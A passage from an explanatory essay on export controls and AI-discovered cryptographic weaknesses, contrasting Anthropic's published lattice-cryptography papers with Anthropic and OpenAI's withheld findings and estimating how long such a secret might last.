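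China's own government then obstructed the sales, and permission from the seller's government is of little use if the buyer's government wants a domestic supplier. Beijing had discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in January Chinese customs officers held up the H200. By late February Nvidia had still earned nothing from H200 sales in China. Chinese buyers have also found a partial substitute. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's newest chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models (*DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, TechNode, December 2026).

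### Published and withheld cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI have also restricted knowledge themselves. Late in 2026, their models began to find weaknesses in encryption. Within a week, the public learned of two sets of results, which the companies handled in opposite ways.

On November 30 Anthropic published four papers by an unreleased Claude model on lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and finding the grid point nearest to a given position is very hard in hundreds of dimensions. Several new cryptographic standards rely on such problems because a future quantum computer should not be able to solve them quickly, although it could quickly solve the factoring problem behind RSA. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows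 far more slowly than exponential time. For a problem of size n = 1,000, an exponential method might take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, while one that takes n^(log₂ n) steps would need about 2⁹⁹.

A panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break the two main US standards, but expected others to improve it (*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, Cryptography Incident Review Group, November 2026). The panel could check the work at once because it was published, whereas GCHQ's mathematicians in the 1970s could not ask outsiders to check theirs.

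On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They had told the US government first, and withheld the methods and the names of the affected algorithms (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, December 2026). They said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the newer standards were unaffected. After a briefing from the United States, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, The Record, December 2026).

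The findings were treated differently mostly because their risks differ. The published attack needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has, while the withheld findings concern algorithms in everyday use. Security researchers usually tell the people who can fix a flaw before they tell everyone else. The companies also have a commercial reason to withhold the findings, because their customers include banks and software firms that rely on this cryptography. The companies rely on it too, and have brought forward their own move to the new standards to the first half of 2027. A commercial seller with millions of customers can therefore have a stronger reason for silence than one with none, at least while those customers are exposed.

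This silence differs from GCHQ's because the companies announced that the weaknesses exist, so users know they should switch. Neither company has said that the government ordered it to keep quiet. But the government, which had neither ordered nor owned the research, learned the details before the public did and may be able to use them to read foreign messages until other countries switch. It told its ally Britain, much as it once shared submarine reactors with the British.

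Competitors could end the secrecy at any time. Two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that others can too. Google DeepMind is already working in this area, and in early November it announced two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an older form of the encryption system (*Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*, Digg, November 2026). The announcement also helps rivals, who now know that the search is worth the computing time.

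Suppose, for illustration, that five other groups are capable of finding the same results, and that each has a chance p of doing so in any month. The probability that none of them has succeeded after t months is

(1 − p)^(5t)

If p is 1 percent, the secret has a 74 percent chance of lasting six months and a 30 percent chance of lasting two years. If p is 5 percent, those chances fall to 21 percent and 0.2 percent. Nobody outside the companies can say which value of p is closer. The best Chinese models are only months behind, so two years looks optimistic. A group that found the weakness also might not announce it.

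The secret needs to last only until users replace the weak algorithms. The two companies plan to do that within about seven months, but banks, governments and makers of long-lived equipment usually need years to change their cryptography. If the weaknesses affect encryption as well as signatures, messages an adversary has already recorded will stay vulnerable after the change.
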